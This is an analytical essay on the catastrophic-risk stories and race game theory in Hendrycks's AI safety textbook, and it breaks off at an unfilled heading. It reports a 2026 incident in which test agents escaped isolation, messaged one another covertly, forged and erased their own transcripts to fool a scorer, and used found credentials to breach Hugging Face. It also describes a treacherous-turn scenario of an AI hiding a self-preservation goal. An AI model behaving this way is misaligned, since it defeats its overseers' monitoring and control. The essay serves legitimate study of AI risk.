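# Risk scenarios in Dan Hendrycks's "Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society"

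## The five stories and what each is meant to show

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He published it online in 2024, and CRC Press brought out a printed edition at the end of that year. The first chapter is about catastrophic risks from AI, meaning risks of devastating harm to very large numbers of people, and sorts them into four sources. Malicious use is deliberate harm by people who have AI. The AI race is competition that pushes companies or states to accept dangers they would rather avoid. Organisational risks are accidents and failures of care among those who build AI, and rogue AIs are systems that escape human control.

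The chapter illustrates these four sources with five short hypothetical stories. There is one each for malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and two for the AI race. No story is much longer than a page, and none names people or places. They are meant to help readers picture processes that the chapter otherwise describes in general terms.

The most relevant event since the book's publication came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems, some of which turned out to have no solution. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation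 had discovered a way to message one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The incident has something in common with most of the five stories but doesn't fully match any of them.

### Bioterrorism

A biotechnology startup builds an AI model for designing cures and releases it to approved researchers. Within weeks, the full model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group has tried for years to make a lethal virus but failed because it lacked the expertise. It now uses the model to design one and to overcome the obstacles to producing it. The virus spreads silently for months and kills millions of people.

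Hendrycks assumes that some groups want to cause mass death but are held back by a lack of skill, which AI could supply. He cites an estimate that 30,000 people can now create new pathogens, and argues that AI assistants could multiply that number and increase the risk in proportion. That proportionality is doubtful because it treats every newly capable person as equally likely to attempt an attack and ignores the need for materials, money and patience. But the story requires only one such group and a model that can supply the skills it lacks, including the practical skill to produce a virus as well as design it.

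The whole scenario depends on that step, and the chapter supports it largely with evidence from neighbouring fields. In the most striking example, researchers in 2022 altered a drug-design system to favour toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The example involves chemical rather than biological weapons, and the candidates would take further work to turn into weapons.

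The July break-in is relevant to a different step in the story, the leak. OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had breached Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). This makes it easier to believe that a leading company could lose control of a dangerous system. Still, those agents ran on OpenAI's systems and reached outward, whereas the extremists in the story have their own copy of the model. The agents were also skilled at hacking, where a computer can check each attempt at once. Laboratory work offers no such feedback, so the incident is little evidence about biological skill. Hendrycks has a good reason for keeping the story vague, which is to avoid inspiring anyone, but it means he gives the least detail about the step that most needs checking.

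### Automated Warfare

Officers begin by asking AI systems for advice, which proves better than their own judgment. Then a new weapon cuts the time a target has to respond. Fearing a surprise attack, military leaders give AI systems the authority to retaliate and gradually drop the "human in the loop". They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer everyone to automate less, but they do not trust their rivals to hold back. One day a system mistakenly detects an attack and fires. The other side's systems retaliate, and the war is over before anyone works out how it began.

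Hendrycks calls this a flash war, by analogy with the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Cities destroyed in a flash war would not recover as quickly as share prices did.

The false alarm is the most plausible part of the story. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be wrong. Such an error starts a war only if someone has already let a machine act on it, so the story depends on whether leaders would delegate that decision. Hendrycks thinks they would, mainly because of competitive pressure, as each side fears being slower than the other. He also offers two precedents, but both are weaker than they look.

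One is Libya, where, Hendrycks writes, fully autonomous drones were "likely" first used in March 2020, when a drone operating without human oversight "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), the paper from which the chapter grew, takes the phrase from a report by a United Nations panel of experts. The phrase describes an attack from a distance but does not establish whether a person chose the target. Hendrycks qualifies the claim of first use with "likely", but then states without qualification that the drone operated without human oversight.

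The other precedent is MonsterMind, a system that the US National Security Agency was developing, according to a 2014 leak, to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Retaliation without human involvement was only suggested as a future capability, and the *Wired* article the chapter cites uses the word "could" in its headline. The case therefore shows a willingness to automate defense, though the chapter offers it as evidence that a willingness to let computers retaliate already exists.

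The July 2026 incident is relevant to the story's last scene, in which people cannot diagnose the source of the problem in time. By Forlini's account, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI, believing it might be a victim, contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July. If a company full of specialists can take days to identify the source of an attack, it is easy to believe that people with only minutes would fail to. But nobody had given those agents weapons, and the incident provides no evidence about whether a general would.

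### Autonomous Economy

In this story, people gradually hand work over to AI systems, and nobody has an accident or means any harm. They start with small jobs such as drafting emails, then hand over larger ones with less supervision. Companies that automate whole departments undercut those that do not, so the rest automate too. Developers copy the best-performing models, along with any traits, such as charm or deception, that help a model spread. The book describes this as natural selection among AIs. As the systems deal more with one another, business speeds up until people cannot follow it, which gives people a reason to hand over still more. Human skills decay, and some people come to believe that AIs should have rights. By the time the systems do harm, switching them off is nearly impossible.

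Much of this describes ordinary automation, which people have so far survived. The story differs in its feedback loop, where delegation makes the economy too fast for humans to oversee, and the loss of oversight makes further delegation sensible. Without that loop, a society could delegate a great deal and still choose where to stop.

A small instance of the loop occurred during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts of agents' activity and too little time to read them, so they relied on other AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI's report contains another parallel to the story, a trait that grew without anyone wanting it. The company trains its agents to communicate, but it found that unintended communication among them "rose sharply over the course of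 training", as quoted by Forlini.

Neither observation goes as far as the story's ending. The investigators knowingly delegated work and published the weaknesses of their method. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, while OpenAI was still unaware of it. The July events also did not test what happens when ending the systems would be very disruptive, as it would be in the story, where they run companies and infrastructure. Ending test runs causes little disruption.

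Hendrycks covers the story's last step, from dependence to catastrophe, in only a few sentences. It is also the step he needs least, because he argues elsewhere in the chapter that people who had forgotten how their civilisation worked would no longer be in effective control of it, even if the machines kept serving them well.

### Weak Safety Culture

An AI company hires a chief risk officer only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the next model could make it much easier to hack critical systems, but the other executives reply that the safeguards work well enough and that competitors do less. A few months after release, an inexperienced hacker uses the model to attack a large bank and gets further into its network than any hacker before, but the attack fails. The company blocks that kind of help and changes nothing else. When the officer asks to delay the next model, the chief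 executive points out that the last warning did not come true. The officer resigns but cannot criticize the company because of a non-disparagement agreement, and a more agreeable successor approves the model. A month after its release, terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

The story is meant to show why companies should learn from near misses. The executives take the failed bank attack as proof that their safeguards held. Hendrycks contrasts companies like theirs with "high reliability organisations", such as those that run aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which study every anomaly as a possible future failure. If the executives had treated the attack as a warning, the rest of the story would not have happened.

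This uncomfortably resembles what happened in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments before the models reached Hugging Face. The activity leading up to the breach had begun in May. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

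OpenAI missed a signal, whereas the company in the story heard the warning explained in a meeting and overruled it. Neither Axios nor Forlini reports a risk officer whom colleagues outvoted. In the story a criminal misuses a released product, but OpenAI's agents did the damage themselves, during a test that ran without the usual safeguards. Afterwards OpenAI published a 37-page account, tightened its monitoring and isolation of models, and let outside investigators read transcripts on its premises. The company in the story does none of this. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's repairs go deep enough, because Wijk and colleagues studied the agents rather than the safety culture of the people in charge of them, and their remit excluded both the company's own investigation process and its planned remedies.

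One of the chapter's historical examples of poor safety culture also needs a correction. Hendrycks reports as fact former nuclear launch officer Bruce Blair's disclosure that, before 1977, the US Air Force had set the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles to "00000000". Hendrycks and colleagues make the same claim in the earlier paper, but they cite a January 2014 article whose headline reports the Air Force's denial that the code was ever eight zeros. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the same denial, which the Pentagon had made to Congress after the House Armed Services Committee demanded an answer.

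The evidence for the claim is fairly good, despite the book's bad citation. Blair (2015) replied with Air Force documents. A technical manual in force in 1973 states that the code switches will normally be set to eight zeros, and its launch checklist has no step for entering any other code. A declassified history of Strategic Air Command for 1977 describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that one crew member could sleep on duty without creating a risk of unauthorised launch. Blair was defending his own account, but the documents are specific and support him. The book should have called the claim disputed and cited his reply.

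### Treacherous Turn

A company trains an AI system to plan over long periods in virtual environments, and the system comes to understand that it is an AI in training. The company tests it for bias, for taking more power than a task requires and for other known faults, and trains it further whenever it fails. This training is meant to make the system benevolent, but it learns to pass the tests while keeping a goal of self-preservation. After release it is helpful because an unhelpful system would risk being shut down. Once so many people rely on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, it secures some of its hardware and pursues its own ends.

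The decisive step contains two claims of very different strength. The first is that training a system against a test can teach it to pass without acquiring the quality the test is meant to measure. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's engine software, which lowered emissions only under laboratory conditions. The second is that a system will hold a lasting goal of its own and behave well for months or years until it can act on that goal. The Volkswagen comparison doesn't extend to this claim, because people at Volkswagen wanted the deception, whereas the AI company in the story gets deception despite wanting the opposite.

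The July incident is about as direct as evidence gets for the weaker claim. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks without solving them. The agents inferred from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained in the wrong way, though it apparently made no such check. To avoid disqualification, they began forging and erasing records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained successful forgeries, all on a small scale.

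The incident offers little support for the bolder claim. The agents were trying to pass the task in front of them, and they did not wait for a better opportunity or keep their reasoning out of logs that people could later read. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a lone system protecting its own survival. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. A system that could carry out a treacherous turn would give no warning, so the episode shows either that current agents cannot do what the story describes or that they have not yet had reason to do it.

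Behind the story stands a short argument about power-seeking. Hendrycks calls its three premises plausible but not certain:

1. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and the imperfect ones may still look attractive to deploy, partly because of competition.
3. Some of these imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

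If all three are true, he concludes, power-seeking AIs could lead to human disempowerment.

The incentives in the first premise can already be observed, since a single company launches tens of thousands of agents for one round of tests. The first half of the second premise is close to a truism, because perfect control is the stricter standard. OpenAI's conduct supports the second half. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating strategies it has observed but that some still slip through, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, is now publicly available. However, OpenAI stresses that its public models run with safeguards that were not used in the test.

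The argument therefore depends on the third premise. Hendrycks supports it by arguing that power helps with almost any goal. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. He expects this tendency to be strongest where goals are ambitious and supervision is weak. OpenAI's findings fit that expectation. Forlini reports that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a great deal of time and computation to spend on it. They found Hugging Face credentials and used them to seek deeper access to another company's servers. The agents were pursuing means to an end, as the premise predicts, but they were not seeking power over people, and their recorded reasons mostly concerned the scorer.

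Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion is only about what could happen. The argument leaves out whether agents that seek power would succeed against defenders who have powerful systems of their own.

### The stories combined

Hendrycks expects the sources of risk to combine, and near the end of the chapter he sketches three ways this might happen. In the first, a commercial race leads a company to save money on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. In the second, a hurried and careless research team mistakes gains in general ability for gains in safety. More capable models arrive sooner, leaving less time to learn to control them, and the faster pace intensifies the race until a company releases a system that it cannot control. In the third, military rivalry produces more powerful and more autonomous weapons, so any loss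 of control would kill more people.

The five stories already mix different kinds of risk. Bioterrorism depends on a leak that happens before any terrorist appears, and the executives in Weak Safety Culture use their competitors as an excuse. The July incident also combined poor monitoring with agents pursuing an unintended goal, though no human attacker took part. Hendrycks concludes that if one weakness contributes to another, work on information security or corporate governance also reduces the risk from rogue AIs, and technical research on control should not be the only remedy.

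### How far a story can serve as evidence

Hendrycks gives no dates or probabilities for the stories. He says that some of the chapter's scenarios are more likely than others and that some are mutually exclusive, but he does not say which. Autonomous Economy and Treacherous Turn seem mutually exclusive, since the first has many competing systems gradually moving out of human control and the second has a single system escaping by stealth.

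When a story is read as a forecast, each step that adds vivid detail also makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have. The whole story then has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. However, a list of hazards can include stories that are incompatible with one another. When scenarios are mutually exclusive, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their separate chances, so a set of individually unlikely stories can still add up to a serious risk.

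This is roughly Hendrycks's own defence. He appeals to risk management, whose practitioners ask "what could go wrong?" before anything has. That is a sound reason to list risks, but it does not justify ranking them, as the chapter does. Hendrycks thinks failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover, and he calls the mechanisms behind rogue AIs more speculative. The five stories cannot support this ranking, because he tells them all with the same confidence.

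The Hugging Face incident does not support the ranking either, and one incident at one company is not enough to reverse it. The incident most resembled the stories of the careless company and the system that games its tests, and it offered only incidental evidence about war and the economy. Incidents are more useful for testing single steps in a story, but this one did not test the steps that matter most in the two deadliest. It remains to be seen whether commanders in Automated Warfare would keep a person in the decision between an alarm and a launch, and whether a model would let novices in Bioterrorism do what they could not do without one.

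## Why rivals race: the book's game theory

Hendrycks ranks AI races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, and he gives his reasoning in chapter 7. He uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain how companies or states could cause a disaster that all of them wanted to avoid. If he is right, warning them of the danger will not be enough, because they may understand it and still race.

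The models can show when racing is rational, but they do not compare races with terrorism or accidents, so "most likely" is Hendrycks's own judgement.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The police have caught Alice and Bob breaking into a house and are holding them in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess to planning a burglary, each serves three. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose Alice cares only about her own sentence. If Bob stays silent, confessing saves her one year, and if Bob confesses, it saves her five. Confessing is therefore her dominant strategy, the best choice whatever Bob does. Bob reasons the same way, so both serve three years when they could have served one.

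Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium because neither prisoner can do better by changing only their own choice. It is also Pareto inefficient because another outcome would be better for at least one prisoner and worse for neither. Greater intelligence would not help the prisoners. Hendrycks sees the same structure in military spending, where each nation arms itself regardless of what its rivals do, and all of them pay for weapons that leave their relative strength unchanged.

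One way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma is to change the payoffs. Hendrycks imagines a gang that punishes informers with the equivalent of three more years in prison. Confessing while a partner stays silent now costs three years instead of none, so silence becomes the best reply to silence. Confession is still the best reply to confession, because it brings six years while silence brings eight. This is a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over whether the rivals are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt.

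### What repetition changes

Rivals usually meet more than once, so they can punish defection and reward cooperation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which strategies played the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another repeatedly. A simple strategy called tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, frequently won. It never outscores its partner within a match, but it wins tournaments because two cooperators earn more together than two defectors do. It therefore needs enough cooperative partners to succeed.

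Cooperation of this kind breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect. Cooperating in the round before therefore gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When the end is uncertain, helping is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting again is greater than the helper's loss divided by the gain from a returned favour. If a player loses 1 point by helping and gains 3 when the favour is returned, the chance of meeting again must be above one third.

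Hendrycks treats AI races as repeated games and compares the companies that released chatbots first to players who start defecting and lead the others to defect too. However, many people who favour racing expect the winner to gain a permanent lead. If they are right, the race has a last round, and nobody will be able to punish the winner afterwards. If leads are temporary, the rivals will meet again and restraint is more likely.

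Repeating the game also makes extortion possible. An extortionist mostly reciprocates its partner's moves but sometimes defects against a cooperative partner, rarely enough that the partner still does best by cooperating. In one such strategy, Extort-2, a player who defected while its partner cooperated has only a one-third chance of cooperating in the next round. Extortionists outscore most of their partners but do badly against each other, so they last only where they are rare.

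Hendrycks worries that AI systems could use extortion on an enormous scale. A system might spread a slow-acting pathogen and offer the cure in return for obedience, or threaten to torture vast numbers of simulated minds. An AI that cared impartially about everyone would be especially vulnerable to the second threat, so making AIs altruistic could make them easier to extort. He grants that such extortion may be unlikely. The tournaments are weak evidence for these scenarios, since they show only that extortion can benefit a player in a game with two moves and fixed scores. The simulated-minds case also depends on whether software can suffer, a question outside game theory.

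### Ten per cent against ninety-nine

In a starker example from Chapter 1, military leaders estimate that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AIs, which could mean extinction, while refusing to automate carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Hendrycks writes that rational leaders may accept the 10% risk. Whether they should depends on how bad defeat would be, which he leaves open, and on what the enemy does. The 99% estimate makes most sense if the enemy automates, and in that case the enemy's weapons already endanger everyone.

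A few extra assumptions, added here and not taken from Hendrycks, turn the example into a game. Let victory be worth 1, defeat 0.5 and extinction 0. Equal sides each win half the time, and a side that automates alone wins 99% of the time. Each side that automates adds an independent 10% risk of extinction. One side's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival refrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
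| **Refrain** | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| **Automate** | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Automating alone, for instance, gives an expected payoff of 0.9 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5), or about 0.90. If both sides automate, humanity survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9, and each side's average payoff if it does is 0.75, so the expected payoff is about 0.61. Each side does better by automating whatever the other does, yet both would prefer the 0.75 they would get if neither automated, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When both automate, the total chance of extinction is 19%, although neither government added more than 10%.

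The result depends on the value assigned to defeat. Once that value reaches about 0.80, automating first no longer beats mutual restraint, so it stops being dominant. Above about 0.81, restraint is better whatever the rival does. Leaders who think losing a war is less than about a fifth as bad as extinction therefore have no reason to automate first. Hendrycks would reply that people at war often see the conflict as a struggle for existence, and the Cold War offers some support for this. But then the danger depends on leaders' beliefs about defeat, which can change, as well as on the structure of the game.

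### The Attrition model and its 33%

For companies, Hendrycks uses what he calls the Attrition model. It resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Competitors bid for a prize with risk instead of money, each offering the highest probability of catastrophe it will tolerate. The highest bidder takes the whole prize unless the catastrophe happens first, and the loser is exposed to the risk too. According to Hendrycks, two competitors with the same understanding of the race will each accept up to a 33% chance of an outcome as bad as the prize is good.

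He does not derive the figure, but a simple break-even calculation produces it. Let the prize be worth X, the catastrophe −X and quitting 0, and let each company have an even chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If p is the probability of catastrophe, staying in the race is worth

½(1 − p)X − pX.

This is zero when p = 1/3. At any lower risk, staying in is better than quitting.

The acceptable risk is very sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to about 5% if the catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good, or to about 17% if there are five equal competitors instead of two. It rises if quitting offers no protection. A company that quits while its rivals continue still would not survive an extinction, and if its departure leaves the risk unchanged, it has no safety reason to quit at any level of risk.

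This last problem affects Hendrycks's own use of the figure. He suggests that market pressure may make companies value winning almost as highly as survival, and concludes that they might risk a 33% chance of existential catastrophe for the "prize" of continuing to exist. But if losing the race is as bad for a company as the catastrophe, quitting is worth −X, not 0. By the same calculation, the company should then accept any risk short of certainty. So the 33% figure is best read as showing that rational competitors can accept a horrifying risk, not as an estimate of the risk that any actual company accepts.

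Hendrycks calls this a toy model and expects real races to be worse. Competitors may misjudge how dangerous their systems are, and those who underestimate the danger are more likely to stay in the race. Repeated races would also increase the overall risk. If each had a one-third chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of the first three would be about 30%.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the fear among Manhattan Project scientists that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 33%.

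### Fear, and larger groups

Hendrycks explains military races with the Security Dilemma, in which a race can start even when no state is seeking gain. A peaceful state notices that another has better weapons and builds up its own to be safe. The other state sees the build-up and responds. Both become less safe, although neither intended to attack. Since fear drives the process, reassurance might reverse it. Hendrycks suggests that a state can credibly signal that it would keep to an international standard by regulating AI strictly at home. This works only if other states can see the restraint, which is harder with software than with missile silos.

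With more than two players, the race becomes a collective action problem, in which choices that are rational for each party leave the whole group worse off. One of Hendrycks's examples is a forest of Californian redwoods that average more than 350 feet tall. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same sunlight with much less growth, but a single tree that stayed short would be shaded by the others.

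In Hendrycks's formal version, *b* is each member's benefit when everyone contributes and *c* is the cost of contributing. If the rest of the group contributes, a member gets *b* − *c* by contributing and *b* by free riding. If the rest free ride, the member gets −*c* by contributing and 0 by free riding. Free riding is better by *c* in both cases. Hendrycks uses this reasoning to explain the Automated Warfare and Autonomous Economy stories, in which each state or company automates to keep up with its rivals until none of them controls the pace.

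These payoffs are based on the assumption that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference. That is reasonable for a voter or a commuter but doubtful for advanced AI, where few companies can build the strongest systems. If the leader slows down, the others have less catching up to do. A small group can also monitor its members more easily, but this helps only while outsiders cannot quickly replace a cautious company.

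Hendrycks's remedies are social pressure and outside enforcement. He illustrates enforcement with Steven Pinker's "Pacifist's dilemma". When an authority imposes a penalty of 15 for aggression, a victory worth 10 becomes a loss of 5. Peace is worth 5, so attacking no longer makes sense.

But his table for the situation without an authority contains a mistake. Peace is worth 105 in it, because he adds 100 for profit, while victory is worth only 10. With those numbers, nobody would attack a peaceful neighbour. If peace is worth 5 in both tables, the example works, and the penalty is what deters an attack. The harder problem is that the major powers have no authority above them to impose the penalty.

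### Why bargains fail

Hendrycks uses bargaining theory to explain why rivals sometimes cannot strike a deal to avoid a harmful race. He begins with a lawsuit. A customer who slipped in a shop has a 60% chance of winning $40,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. On average, the customer would gain $14,000 by going to court and the owner would lose $34,000, so any settlement between those figures is better for both. War also harms both sides, so a similar range of acceptable deals should normally exist.

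A deal can still collapse because one side cannot commit to keeping it. Hendrycks describes three such commitment problems:

- **Power shifts.** A state whose AI is improving quickly cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now.
- **First-strike advantage.** A state that would gain by attacking first has reason to act before the advantage disappears.
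- **Indivisibility.** Some prizes cannot be shared. Hendrycks imagines an AI training system that would bring world domination to its owner but would lose its special power if rivals divided its computing hardware between them.

The third explanation, indivisibility, is the least convincing. Rivals who cannot divide a machine could still inspect it together, share its benefits or agree not to run it, and Hendrycks notes that side payments sometimes settle disputes over indivisible goods. They more likely fail to agree because they fear someone will seize the machine, which would again be a shift in power.

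Poor information can also prevent a deal. Suppose the customer believes the case has a 90% chance of success, while the owner thinks it has only 20%. The customer now expects $26,000 from a trial and the owner expects to lose only $18,000, so no settlement satisfies both. AI could create similar gaps, because it is hard to tell how capable a rival's system is, and both sides have reasons to bluff. More hopefully, Hendrycks suggests that if the United States and China came to agree about the danger of AI, they might find that slowing down was in their own interest.

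### Is an AI race really a Prisoner's Dilemma?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) build an argument on that possibility. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people in every cognitive domain. The argument starts with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, which form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise these numbers in three steps.

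The book arrives at a Stag Hunt by changing three payoffs. It first lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing increases several catastrophic risks at once. Making AI follow its users' intentions would address only one of these risks. It would not stop a malicious user, a preventive war or a gradual surrender of power to machines. Next, the book lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring lasting dominance. Rivals could steal the leading model, copy it or sabotage the project. Finally, it raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could bring safety research, protection against misuse and less risk of war.

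After the first two steps, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, while racing still beats holding back if the rival races. A state would therefore lose nothing by racing and might gain. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only in the third step, which adds the extra benefits of cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the numbers matters, but that order depends on how much cooperation would achieve, which they do not try to estimate.

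Shared extinction risk can produce the same change without those benefits. In the military example above, if the risk that each side adds rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes, mutual restraint is still worth 0.75, but automating alone is now worth only 0.70. If the rival automates, automating too is still slightly better than refraining, at 0.37 against 0.35. Convincing both governments that the danger is greater would thus remove the temptation to automate first, but each would still fear being left behind if the other automated.

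This seriously qualifies Hendrycks's account but does not refute it, because both sides in a Stag Hunt can still end up racing if neither trusts the other. However, reliable information about the other side may be enough to prevent a race in a Stag Hunt, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma somebody has to punish defectors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate verification, which tells each party whether the others are complying, from enforcement, which penalizes cheating. The large computing centres that train advanced AI are fairly easy to monitor, though inspections can expose secrets and more efficient methods may one day make such centres unnecessary. They admit that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. They also decline to say whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race, which is the case that worries governments most.

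### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, staff at the companies asked the US government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In language close to chapter 7's, they wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

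OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. He also said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A company in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma would not stop while its rivals continued, so the pause is slight evidence that companies have other motives too. But OpenAI had just suffered an alarming failure of its own, and a pause for repairs sets a company back much less than a lasting slowdown.

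The statement does not prove that the companies are in a Stag Hunt. Many insiders want to be able to slow down together, but players in a Prisoner's Dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The two games differ in what a company would do if it could see that all its rivals had stopped. The statement doesn't reveal this, because its signers ask for tools rather than a pause now. The signatures do show that many people inside the companies understand the danger and still don't expect their employers to slow down alone, as one would expect from Hendrycks's models.

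In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. A private agreement would be quicker than an international one, but companies that had not signed could overtake those that had, and agreements between rivals to hold back their products generally raise concerns under competition law. Government involvement could help with both problems, which gave the staff a practical reason to address their request to Washington.

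### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks's later work relies much more on threats. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. The paper rejects a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It instead proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to gain permanent dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project.

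Rivals would begin with espionage. They could then covertly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his colleagues think these threats already deter states to some degree. To keep the threats from leading to war, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

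One of the book's explanations for war, in chapter 7, is that fear of a rival's growing power gives a state reason to attack early. The MAIM proposal is meant to use the same fear to prevent war, by persuading the rival not to seek that power.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing only if a failed attempt would leave it worse off than restraint. If sabotage just put both sides back on equal terms, a state would lose nothing by trying. The wasted cost of a huge project or the danger of a wider conflict might be enough to deter it, but that danger is also the main objection to the plan.

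Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum press this objection. If projects become hard to hack, missiles will be the only threat left, and a government could fire them at a data centre it wrongly believed held a forbidden system. They also doubt that MAIM could last, since continued progress in algorithms and chips might eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary. But deterrence could buy time for safety research and negotiation, and an unrestrained race carries its own risk of nuclear war. They leave open whether states should try MAIM but recommend cooperation either way.

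*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the work. Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, from theft by rogue actors, but they also rely on intelligence agencies being able to get into the projects. The two aims are compatible if those agencies remain far more skilled than any terrorist group, but the paper itself warns that AI could give small groups hacking abilities that only states once had.

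## How the book was received and where its arguments are disputed

### Endorsements, teaching and reviews

The printed edition of Hendrycks's book opens with praise from three computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, calls it an important resource, and David Krueger of Cambridge calls it a must-read. Boaz Barak of Harvard is more guarded, calling it the most comprehensive case that AI raises catastrophic risks and worth reading "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments". Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so these show that prominent researchers were willing to recommend it but are weak evidence that its arguments are right.

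Independent reviews are hard to find, and most evidence of the book's use in teaching comes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Hendrycks's organisation. In *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, CAIS announced a free online course for July to October 2024, with nine weeks of small-group discussion followed by a four-week personal project. The course required about five hours a week and no technical background. Smith (2025), a CAIS programme manager, wrote in a message titled *AI Safety & Society Textbook* that the course had taught more than 500 students by June 2025. Smith also offered lecture slides to other teachers but did not say how many use them.

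Scholars have argued much more with Hendrycks's papers of 2023 than with the textbook, and most of all with his claims about evolution.

### The evolutionary argument

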